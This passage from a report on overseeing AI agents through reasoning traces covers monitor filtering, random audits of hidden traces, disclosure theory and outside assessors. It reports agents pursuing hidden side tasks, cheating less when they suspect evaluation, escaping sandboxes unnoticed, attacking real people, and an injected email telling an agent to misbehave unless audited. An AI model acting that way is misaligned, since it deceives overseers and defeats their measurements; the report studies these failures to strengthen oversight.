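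In seven of the eight combinations of monitor model and task set, some form of filtering did better than showing the monitor everything. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SHADE-Arena. The reasoning still had some use, since the action-only monitor was the worst option in five of the eight combinations and was never the best.

Extracting the relevant passages first helped most on the programming tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor and a false-positive rate of 1%, this method raised the catch rate by 16.8 percentage points over the best alternative, averaged across five reasoning models. For subtle side tasks, the gain was 19.9 points. The overall gain was 31.5 points when the researchers used the stronger GPT-4.1 for the final judgment, but part of that comes from the better model.

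The transcripts suggest why extraction worked. Agents often wrote openly about the side task and sometimes quoted it. The monitor had the user's full instructions, but it concluded that the user must have asked for the side task and didn't flag it. The second model was given only a few passages and the main task, which made it more likely to notice that they didn't match.

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 misbehaving runs had incriminating raw traces, and a monitor that flagged 65% of those traces caught 52 runs. Suppose an extractor keeps the incriminating passage in 90% of the 80 traces, and the second model flags 90% of the passages it receives. Together they would catch about 65 runs. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because an ideal reader of the raw traces would catch all 80.

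Extraction can also fail. On SHADE-Arena, the extractor often left out the most suspicious quotations because it treated the agent's justification as valid or the side task as harmless. Filtering helped smaller monitors more than larger ones, so its advantage may shrink as monitors improve. But the runs were at most about 40,000 tokens long, and filtering may help more on real runs, which can be far longer.

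The same experiments show how trace length can distort a comparison between models. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing subtle side tasks 61.7% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 20.0% with it on, when its transcripts were about ten times as long. (With the mode off, the researchers counted everything except tool calls as reasoning.) But when they used the best monitoring method for each version, reasoning models were easier to monitor than their non-reasoning versions in all four comparisons. The longer traces contained more evidence, but the simple monitor could not use it.

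These results favour raw traces with a good filter, not the summaries that providers return. The extractor had access to the whole trace, searched it for suspicious passages and kept the agent's own words. A provider's summariser may not search for misbehaviour, and the overseer can't check the original text if a summary is vague.

### Missing information and failure to use it

Anwar and colleagues put this distinction into mathematical form. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y whether the output involves misbehaviour. They define uplift as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that:

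0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

The term I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between misbehaviour and the trace, given the prompt. It measures how much, on average, the trace reduces uncertainty about misbehaviour for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, no monitor can gain anything from the trace. If it is 0.005, in units based on natural logarithms, the gain in accuracy is at most 10 percentage points. A summary made from the trace alone can't contain more information about misbehaviour than the trace does, so the limit on the accuracy gain is no higher for the summary.

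The limit is most useful when traces contain little information. If half of all runs misbehave and the trace always reveals which ones, the mutual information is about 0.69 and the formula gives a limit above 100 points, but the true gain can't exceed 50. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare misbehaviour. If 4% of runs misbehave, a monitor that labels every run innocent is 96% accurate, so even perfect traces could add only 4 points.

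A trace can also contain information about the output without showing whether the model misbehaved. A coding agent's trace might reveal which method it will use but not whether it will hard-code the test answers. This limits the argument that agents must write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Anwar and colleagues show that when a model needs its trace to solve a task, the trace must contain information about the output. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for the trace to help a monitor.

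Even when the evidence is in the trace, a real monitor can fail to use it. Anwar and colleagues divide this failure into two kinds of error:

- The information gap is the monitor's failure to work out from the trace what the agent will do, for example because the agent uses a private code.
- Elicitation error is the monitor's failure to judge correctly whether the agent's output counts as misbehaviour.

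They expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models are not very good at hiding messages in their reasoning. METR saw a similar failure of judgment when GPT-4o monitored an agent's actions. GPT-4o identified that the agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding security holes, but did not flag the run, on the grounds that the tool might help with the main task of extracting a secret from another model. METR found it relatively common for monitors to identify the offending behaviour but not rate it suspicious enough to flag.

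The two errors need different remedies. Using the agent's own model as the monitor automatically removes the information gap, and Anwar and colleagues say this explains why, in an earlier experiment, a model trained to write in hidden codes was its own best monitor. Using the same model doesn't reduce elicitation error, though. That takes a more capable monitor, more computation or a better way of asking the question.

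An overseer can find out which problem is more serious by having careful readers check the raw traces of misbehaving runs that the monitor missed. In this section's first example, the monitor missed 46 runs. The readers would find no evidence in 20 of them, evidence only in the raw trace in another 20, and evidence in both the raw trace and the summary in the remaining 6. A better monitor could catch only those 6, while access to raw traces could help catch up to 20 more. The readers should also receive some innocent runs without being told which are which, because someone who knows that an agent cheated can easily read guilt into an ambiguous sentence.

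### What a clean summary and a clean raw trace support

Suppose that 4% of a company's runs contain misbehavior and that its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, whatever it reads. Using the same invented values of w, s and m, we can calculate the probability that an unflagged run contains misbehavior.

| What the monitor read | Catch rate | Chance that an unflagged run misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
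| Nothing | | 4.0% |
| The summary | 54% | 1.9% |
| The raw trace | 72% | 1.2% |
| The raw trace, with no incriminating text missed | 80% | 0.8% |

A clean summary, one in which the monitor found nothing, therefore roughly halves the chance of misbehaviour in this example. To conclude that the raw trace was also clean, the overseer needs an estimate of s for that provider's summaries and that type of misbehaviour.

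A clean raw trace is stronger evidence because no summariser could have removed anything from it. Its strength depends on w, which is probably lower for short, careless actions and for models whose developers penalised the content of their reasoning. If w were 40% instead of 80%, the chance of misbehaviour after a clean raw trace would be 2.6% instead of 1.2%.

A large number of clean runs doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose the company monitors 3,000 runs and reviewers find no misbehaviour in the ones the monitor flags. With 95% confidence, the rate of detectable misbehaviour is at most about 0.1%. Dividing by the catch rate gives an upper limit on all misbehaviour of about 0.19% from summaries or 0.14% from raw traces. If agents wrote down only a tenth of their misbehaviour, those limits would rise to 1.5% and 1.1%. Clean summaries and clean raw traces set no limit on misbehaviour that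 agents never write down.

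## Auditing a random sample of hidden traces

So far, every estimate for the company's 6,000 hidden runs has depended on an assumption about them, such as that they resemble visible runs of the same length. The company can avoid such assumptions if someone with access to the raw traces, such as the provider or an outside assessor, reads a random sample of the hidden runs. The company then knows each run's chance of selection, which does not depend on what the agent did.

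### From 500 readings to an overall rate

Suppose the auditor picks 500 of the 6,000 hidden runs at random and finds misbehaviour in 30 of the 500.

1. The rate in the sample is 30/500, or 6%, which suggests about 360 misbehaving runs among the 6,000.
2. Adding the 40 known cases from the visible runs gives 400 in 10,000, or 4.0%.
3. The standard error of the 6% is √(0.06 × 0.94/500) × √(1 − 500/6,000), or about 1.02 percentage points. The second factor is a small discount for having read a twelfth of the group.
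4. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 2.0 points. Hidden runs make up 60% of the log, so the margin on the overall rate is 1.2 points, and the interval is 2.8% to 5.2%.

The worst-case range for the same log was 60 points wide, from 0.4% to 60.4%. The audit narrows this to an interval 2.4 points wide, but that interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate.

The estimate matches the 4.0% that the company got by weighting its visible runs, but it doesn't assume that run length explains which traces are missing. The audit also tests that assumption. If we treat the 360 hidden cases predicted by weighting as exact, delta is between about 0.67 and 1.33, so the agent fails the 2% standard, which requires delta to be below 0.44. The 5% standard is still undecided because the estimate's interval reaches 5.2%. Reading about 700 traces would have settled it if the rate in the sample had stayed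 at 6%.

If the auditor finds no misbehaviour in the 500 runs, the hidden rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is h, the chance of 500 clean readings is (1 − h)^500, which falls to 5% when h is about 0.6%. This is the 95% upper limit on the hidden rate, which the rule of three approximates as 3/n after n clean readings. Under that limit, at most 36 hidden runs misbehaved, and the overall rate is at most 76 in 10,000, or about 0.8%.

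A random sample therefore makes it much easier to support a claim that misbehavior is rare. If the company reads about 110 randomly chosen traces and finds no misbehavior, it can be 95% confident that misbehavior occurred in fewer than 2% of all runs. Proving this without a random sample would have required reading about 99% of its traces.

A random draw does not help with traces the auditor cannot obtain. Suppose 20 of the 500 have been deleted. If the auditor drops them, the company must again assume that missing runs resemble the others. The company can instead count all 20 as misbehaving for the upper limit, which raises the estimate from 4.0% to 6.4% before any allowance for sampling error. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), a paper on random audits of AI agents, recommends the same treatment for runs that an audit cannot handle properly, because bad runs could otherwise be left out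 of the count.

Random sampling does not correct errors in reading the traces either. If the raw traces reveal only 80% of misbehaviour, finding 30 cases in the sample implies a misbehaviour rate of 7.5% in the hidden traces, not 6%.

### Reading some groups more heavily

The auditor can sample some hidden traces at a higher rate than others. Suppose a safety filter redacted 300 of the hidden traces and a display setting hid the other 5,700. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about 25 redacted traces, although these are the most suspicious. The auditor could instead read 150 of the redacted traces and 350 of the others.

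| Why the trace is hidden | Hidden runs | Audited | Misbehaving among the audited | Runs each audited run stands for | Estimated misbehaving runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | 300 | 150 | 75 | 2 | 150 |
| Display setting | 5,700 | 350 | 4 | 16.3 | 65 |
| Total | 6,000 | 500 | 79 | | 215 |

Adding the 40 visible cases gives an overall estimate of 255 in 10,000, or about 2.6%. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the company chose the probabilities, so it does not have to estimate them. If it left out the weights and applied the raw rate of 79 in 500 to all hidden runs, it would report an overall rate of 9.9%.

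The margin on the overall rate is about 0.6 points. A simple random audit of the same size would have given a margin of 0.9 points, and it would have needed about 980 readings to reach 0.6. The margin for the redacted runs is also much smaller, at about 6 points instead of 19.

Heavier sampling works here because most of the misbehaviour is in a small group that the company could identify beforehand. If the redacted runs had been harmless, the company would have wasted many of the 150 readings, but its estimate would still have been unbiased. As with any weighted sample, every hidden run must have some chance of being selected.

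Zhu and colleagues also allow the probability of an audit to depend on what the agent has done so far in a run, as long as the auditor knows that probability when making the draw and uses it in the weight.

### Rare misbehaviour

Random audits are poor at finding very rare violations. If 6 of the 6,000 hidden runs contain a serious violation, an auditor who reads 500 traces at random has only a 41% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor would have to read almost 2,400 for a 95% chance. An auditor would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen traces without finding misbehavior to show with 95% confidence that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000.

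A targeted search that starts with the most suspicious runs may find rare cases sooner, but its results depend on how the runs are ranked. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an experiment in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

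The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. A search that ranked runs by that monitor's alarms would have put these escapes near the bottom of the list, while a random sample would have included them in proportion to their number.

A company can combine a targeted search with a random sample as long as it counts their results separately. Suppose a targeted search of 200 of the hidden runs finds 5 violations. Those 5 are known cases, like the 40 from the visible runs. The auditor then draws the random sample from the remaining 5,800 hidden runs and applies the sample's rate only to those runs. Adding the 5 cases to the random sample would exaggerate the rate.

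### Checking the results as they arrive

An auditor who reads runs as they come in will want to check the running total, and perhaps stop once the answer seems clear. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the auditor keeps sampling and checking indefinitely.

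A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval for every sample size, and the chance that any of them ever misses is at most 5%. Zhu and colleagues use such a sequence for audits in which each run has probability ε of selection. After n runs with an estimated rate of p, the distance from the estimate to the upper limit is approximately:

√(2 × p × (1/ε − p) × ln 20/n) + 0.77 × ln 20/(ε × n)

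Suppose the auditor selects each of the 6,000 hidden runs with a one-in-twelve chance as it finishes, and again finds a rate of 6%. The distance is about 3.1 points, so the upper limit is 9.1% for hidden runs and 5.9% for all runs. An ordinary one-sided limit, with the sample size fixed in advance, would be about 5.1% for all runs. The limit here is 0.8 points higher because it allows the auditor to check and stop at any time. The auditor still has to plan a length before seeing results, because the formula assumes a sequence tuned to be tight at that length.

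### When the agent can tell which runs will be audited

The calculations so far assume that agents behave the same way in audited and unaudited runs. That may be false if the audit begins before the agent acts and the agent can detect it. Zhu and colleagues derive how large the resulting error can be. Let ε be the audit rate, and let a and u be the misbehaviour rates in audited and unaudited runs.

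1. The true rate is ε × a + (1 − ε) × u.
2. The auditor has labels only for audited runs, so the audit estimates a.
3. The bias is the true rate minus a, which simplifies to (1 − ε) × (u − a).
4. The agent can only act on a difference that it can observe, so u − a is at most D. Here D is the total variation distance between what the agent observes before acting in audited runs and in unaudited ones.

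Therefore:

bias ≤ (1 − ε) × D

D is 0 if audited and unaudited runs look exactly alike to the agent, and 1 if it can always tell them apart. If D is 0.05 and a run is equally likely to be audited or not, the agent can guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But at an audit rate of 20%, the same D allows a bias of up to 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 percentage points. Even with no sampling error, an audit that found misbehaviour in 1% of the runs it checked would be consistent with a true rate of 5%.

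Zhu and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the audited labels alone can remove this uncertainty. If the company knows only that D is at most 0.05, the rate in unaudited runs could be anywhere within 5 percentage points of the rate in audited runs. This is an identified range like those for hidden traces, and more data will not narrow it.

The allowance is a particular problem when misbehaviour is rare, because a company that has to add 4 percentage points to every upper limit can never show that fewer than 1% of runs misbehave. A limit on the ratio between the two rates would be more useful than a limit on their difference, but Zhu and colleagues had too few paired runs (1,000) to establish one.

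Auditing more runs has limited benefit. If D is 1, keeping the bias below 5 points requires auditing at least 95% of runs. At lower rates, extra audits reduce the bias slowly but shrink the interval quickly, so the interval may exclude the true value sooner. Using the misbehaviour they measured in a real model, Zhu and colleagues calculated that the interval would exclude the true value after about 4,900 runs at an audit rate of 5%, and after about 1,600 at 20%.

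#### A constructed case and a real model

To show the worst case, Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that knew whether each run would be audited. The agent was asked to summarise an inbox containing an email in which an attacker instructed it to forward a security code to an outside address unless an audit notice appeared. The audit rate was 20%. The agent attempted the violation in 79.2% of 500 simulated runs, but the audit's estimate was 0.0%, with a 95% upper limit of 6.1%.

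The agent in that simulation followed a script. When Zhu and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the gap was much smaller. They paired user tasks with an attacker's instructions in 560 combinations and ran each one with and without a visible audit notice. The attacker told the agent to skip the violation if it saw the notice. The agent committed the violation in 22.1% of runs without the notice and 14.6% of runs with it, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The notice fully revealed the audit, so D was 1, but the agent mostly failed to use that information. At an audit rate of 20%, the bias was 6.0 points.

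A bias of that size is still enough to make a long audit understate the violation rate. In a live test that audited 776 of 4,000 runs, the true violation rate was 20.5%, but the audit's upper limit was 19.0%. When the researchers repeated the schedule without showing a notice, the upper limit stayed above the true rate throughout. They chose this analysis after the fact, and their preregistered comparison gave a weaker result.

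The experiment shows that a real model will sometimes follow an attacker's instruction to behave well when it sees an audit notice, but not that models evade audits without being told to. The researchers also tried the notice without any instruction to heed it, on the 136 combinations most vulnerable to attack. The violation rate fell from 83.1% to 75.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

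### Auditing after the action

An audit that begins after the agent has acted avoids the problem for that action. Nothing the agent saw before acting could have depended on the draw, so D is 0 however capable the agent is. The company's audit of 500 hidden runs qualifies if the auditor draws the sample after all 6,000 runs have ended. The draw must still be unpredictable, because an agent that could work out a fixed selection rule would know in advance which runs would not be audited.

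The protection covers only actions that are already complete. If one draw applies to a whole run and the auditor starts reading after the first action, the agent might change its behavior before the second. A fresh draw for each action prevents this, because earlier draws reveal nothing about the next one.

However, separate draws estimate the share of actions that are violations, while the company wants the share of runs that contain one. Multiplying the first share by the average number of actions per run gives an upper limit on the second. If 0.5% of actions are violations and runs average ten actions, at most 5% of runs contain a violation. The limit is higher than the true share when those runs contain several violations each. In Zhu and colleagues' data, it would have been at least 1.7 times the true share.

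Some audits cannot wait. Zhu and colleagues give three cases:

- The auditor has to follow a whole run as it happens, because a replay would be a different run.
- The information needed to judge an action will not exist later, either because a retention policy forbids storing it or because the action itself changes it.
- The system asks the user for approval, so it has to decide about the audit before it asks.

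If a provider deleted raw traces as soon as a response was complete, an auditor could not sample them afterwards. Storing the traces briefly, even in encrypted form, would let an auditor draw the sample later.

If an audit has to run before the action, the agent should see exactly the same thing whether or not the audit is running. Tests can detect a difference but can't prove there is none, so a defensible limit on D has to come from the system's design.

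An audit after the action also cannot prevent harm, because the agent has already sent the email. A company can use a monitor to block harmful actions and later random audits to estimate how often agents attempt them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring system. But Zhu and colleagues note that random audits designed to estimate a rate are not yet common for agents.

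### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often consider whether their whole situation is a test. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

That figure shows how often the model raised the possibility, not how often it concluded that it was in a test or whether it then behaved differently. It also needs to be compared with the rate in real runs. If the model raised the same possibility in 90% of real runs, its suspicion would be a poor guide to which runs were tests and would, by itself, account for a D of only 0.06. If it did so in 5% of real runs, its suspicion would account for a D of 0.91.

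A trace that mentions no suspicion of being tested is also inconclusive, because a model can internally represent the difference between testing and deployment without writing it down. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from deployment prompts.

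Evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar production situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

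Claude Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to a prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment built to tempt models into cheating. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

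If a visible audit notice had the same effect as that line and 20% of runs were audited, Fable 5.2 would cheat in 28.6% of all runs, but the audit would give an estimate of 7%.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 link suspicion to decisions more directly than the 96% does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge found internal signs of treating the situation as a test that were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's behavioural audit transcripts, and in 36% of Opus 5.5's. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether suspicion made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

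Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

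Random audits of real runs avoid part of this difficulty because they examine the runs the company wants to know about. A model that wrongly suspects a test during real work may behave better or worse as a result, but a later audit still measures what it did in real use. In a staged test, suspicion may produce behaviour that would not occur in real use.

An agent's suspicion that it is being audited could still affect what the auditor finds in its trace. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. If agents learned which runs an auditor would read, those traces could reveal less than the others even if the agents behaved the same way. The bias formula does not cover misbehaviour that the auditor fails to recognise. A company that tells its agents about audits should therefore give them the same notice in every run.

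## Reading and reporting claims based on traces a developer chose to show

Unlike the traces in a random audit, published traces are usually selected by a developer that has the full set and benefits if readers think its model is safe. Economists have a theory of how to read such evidence, which they first developed for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

### Why silence can be bad news

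Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the basic argument in 1981. In their argument, a seller may stay silent about quality but cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever the seller discloses. As an invented example, suppose developers' misbehaviour rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%. Each developer knows its own rate and wants readers to think it is low.

1. If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 5%. Developers with rates below 5% would therefore gain by publishing.
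2. Once they publish, the silent developers have rates between 5% and 10%, and readers assume 7.5%. Developers below 7.5% now gain by publishing too.
3. The average among the silent rises to 8.75%, and the process continues until only a developer with a rate of 10% has no reason to publish.

Readers who follow this reasoning assume the worst when a developer discloses nothing, and they read vague statements pessimistically. If a developer announces only that its rate is "below 8%", they assume the rate is almost 8%, because a developer with a rate of 3% would have said so.

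Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained a statement of this kind, though about research speed rather than traces. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic credited AI with a significant speed-up of less than a factor of 2. A reader who knew the 1981 argument would have guessed a figure just under 2, which was the central estimate in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

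### When silence means less

The argument assumes that disclosure does not harm the developer and that readers know the evidence exists. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, dropped the first assumption in 1983. Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as looking 2 percentage points worse. A developer with rate t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when t + 2 equals the average rate among silent developers, (t + 10)/2, which gives t = 6%. Developers with rates below 6% publish, and readers assume 8% for the others. If publishing does as much harm as looking 5 points worse, nobody publishes and readers learn nothing from silence.

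Ronald Dye dropped the second assumption in 1985. Suppose a quarter of developers have never measured their rate, and readers cannot tell which. Out of 100 developers:

- 25 have no measurement and say nothing.
- 50 have measured a rate below 6.7% and publish it.
- 25 have measured a higher rate and keep quiet.

Half of the silent developers have an average rate of 5% and the other half have an average of 8.3%, so readers assume 6.7% for all of them. A developer that measured a rate of 9% does better by staying silent, because readers cannot tell it apart from one that never measured its rate.

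Dye's problem applies less to whether hidden traces exist than to what the developer knows about them. Customers can already tell from token counts that a model reasoned, but not whether anyone at the developer searched the traces for a particular kind of misbehaviour. A developer could settle this by publishing a list of its evaluations before running them, so that readers would notice a missing result.

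### Excerpts, system cards and withheld traces

Clean excerpts that a developer picked are almost worthless as evidence of a low misbehaviour rate. A developer with 10,000 raw traces could find five clean ones even if 9,000 of the runs had involved misbehaviour. If half of the runs had involved misbehaviour, five traces drawn at random would all be clean only about 3% of the time, so even that small a random sample would be evidence against a very high rate.

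An incriminating excerpt is better evidence than a reassuring one, since it proves that at least one case occurred and a developer usually has little to gain from showing it. But it doesn't show how often such cases occur, and a developer might publish one to advertise the monitor that caught it.

System cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, make some omissions easier to interpret. If one card includes a monitorability score and the card for the next model does not, readers know that the test exists and that the developer was able to publish the result before. They can reasonably suspect a bad score, though the test may have become unusable, as OpenAI's sandbagging test did late in one training run. Developers also sometimes publish bad results. OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported the "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

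Withholding all raw traces from the public is weak evidence about a model's behaviour, because rivals could copy from them, people could misuse them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold them from customers. The risks are much lower when the reader is an assessor bound to confidentiality. In the example above, reducing the harm to a developer from disclosure from 5 points to half a point would lead every developer with a rate below 9% to disclose, and readers would assume 9.5% for the rest. A developer that refuses to give an assessor a confidential sample should therefore worry readers more than one that refuses to publish its traces.

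### What outside assessors can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer access for outside assessors in late 2026. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's reason for not simply releasing the evidence is that some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

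EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,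 had promised in September.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | Access similar to that of internal risk teams | Depends on each agreed scope | A finding covers raw traces only if the assessor reports reading them |
| Sampling | EconoTimes' account mentions no right to a random draw | Depends on each agreed scope | Without a random draw, cases found set a minimum but not a rate |
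| Redaction | Within preset categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information | Readers may be unable to check a conclusion, even if they trust the assessor |
| Delay or veto | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay | Silence from an assessor during a delay is not good news |

METR's first major report under the Anthropic arrangement, on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, shows how redaction works in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens. It finished the report on 29 October and published it a week later.

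METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the assessors could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up rival developers.

METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This solves Dye's problem, because readers know that the missing evidence exists and that an outsider has seen it. Disclosure can still have drawbacks for Anthropic, so the redactions are not in themselves a sign of bad news. Readers can take the conclusion as METR's own view, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't check. Readers of an assessment at OpenAI should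 look for a similar statement about redactions.

METR has also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages the public could not read and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion in that review that non-public evidence had influenced, which would also be a good habit for claims about hidden traces.

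Developers can give outside assessors confidential access to raw traces. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. An assessor with that access can run new tests and read everything the model writes. But to estimate how often agents misbehaved in a company's past work, the assessor needs a random sample of the logs.

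### The licensing statement

Once someone has read some traces, they still have to report what the evidence supports. Li and colleagues propose attaching a short "licensing statement" to every claim about oversight through reasoning traces. They use "licensing" in the sense of what evidence permits someone to conclude, not in the legal sense. The statement has three parts:

- the property claimed, such as whether a monitor can detect a behaviour, with its definition and scope;
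- the access tier and the text or data examined;
- each link between the evidence and the claim, which the author marks as tested and supported, tested and unsupported, or assumed.

A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs. It is conditionally licensed if at least one of those links is only assumed and none is unsupported. It is not licensed if any of them is unsupported. A link may be unsupported only because a test was inconclusive, so "unsupported" does not mean the link is absent.

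Li and colleagues based this standard on two properties that people often confuse. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor can detect it better than a simple baseline can. In two case studies, evidence for one property did not establish the other.

#### A monitor that failed despite internal evidence

The first study used 200 tasks in which DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could detect whether a given reasoning step was present, with average scores between 0.84 and 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. But classifiers given only the text did about as well, so these scores alone don't show that the trace reflects the computation behind the answer.

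The researchers then suppressed the pattern of activity associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is some causal evidence linking the stated step to the answer, though only 36 of the 59 pairs had verdicts the researchers could compare.

Even so, the jury of language models that judged the analyses identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones across DeepSeek-14B and two other models. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the first null character, so the flaw could not occur as described. Two human reviewers with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well. A monitor may fail because it is bad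 at the subject, so its failure does not prove that the trace was unfaithful.

#### A monitor that succeeded without needing the trace

The second study used 398 multiple-choice questions. One version of each question included a claim that a Stanford professor endorsed a particular wrong answer. With the claim included, DeepSeek-14B chose the endorsed answer on 112 questions. It had answered 48 of those correctly without the claim.

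GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly classified all 22 cases in a test where the professor had swayed the model in half of them. The 95% interval for the monitor's accuracy is 84.6% to 100%. But the monitor also had the answer key, and a rule based only on the model's final answer classified all 22 correctly too, so the test did not show that reading the trace helped. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model for the professor's influence failed. Although 73% of the selected traces mentioned the professor, nothing established that the mention reflected how the influence worked.

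Li and colleagues apply their standard to an imagined university that wants to use this model as a tutor. The evidence justifies using the monitor to flag swayed answers on similar cases. It only conditionally justifies treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning, because nobody tested that link. It does not justify showing students the trace as an account of how the model got its answer.

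### What the statement leaves out

The template covers how researchers selected their cases, but not how many other runs exist or why their traces are missing. Its chain of evidence goes from the model to the trace, the output and the monitor within a run that someone has read. A claim about a misbehaviour rate also needs evidence connecting the runs with readable traces to all runs.

The company might say of its log, "We monitored our agents' reasoning and found misbehaviour in only 1% of runs." The fuller statement below again supposes that a safety filter hid 300 traces and a display setting hid the rest.

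| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Share of 10,000 agent runs in which the agent broke a rule |
| Access tier | Raw traces for 4,000 runs |
| Hidden share | 60% of all runs, 28% of short runs and 92% of long runs |
| Why traces are hidden | Display setting, 5,700; safety filter, 300 |
| Model to trace | Assumed: agents write down their misbehaviour |
| Trace to monitor | Assumed: reviewers find all of it and raise no false alarms |
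| Visible runs to all runs | Unsupported for the 1% figure, because long runs are under-represented; assumed after correcting for length |
| Tipping points | Delta of 0.44 for a 2% limit and 1.28 for a 5% limit |

The company could then rewrite its claim:

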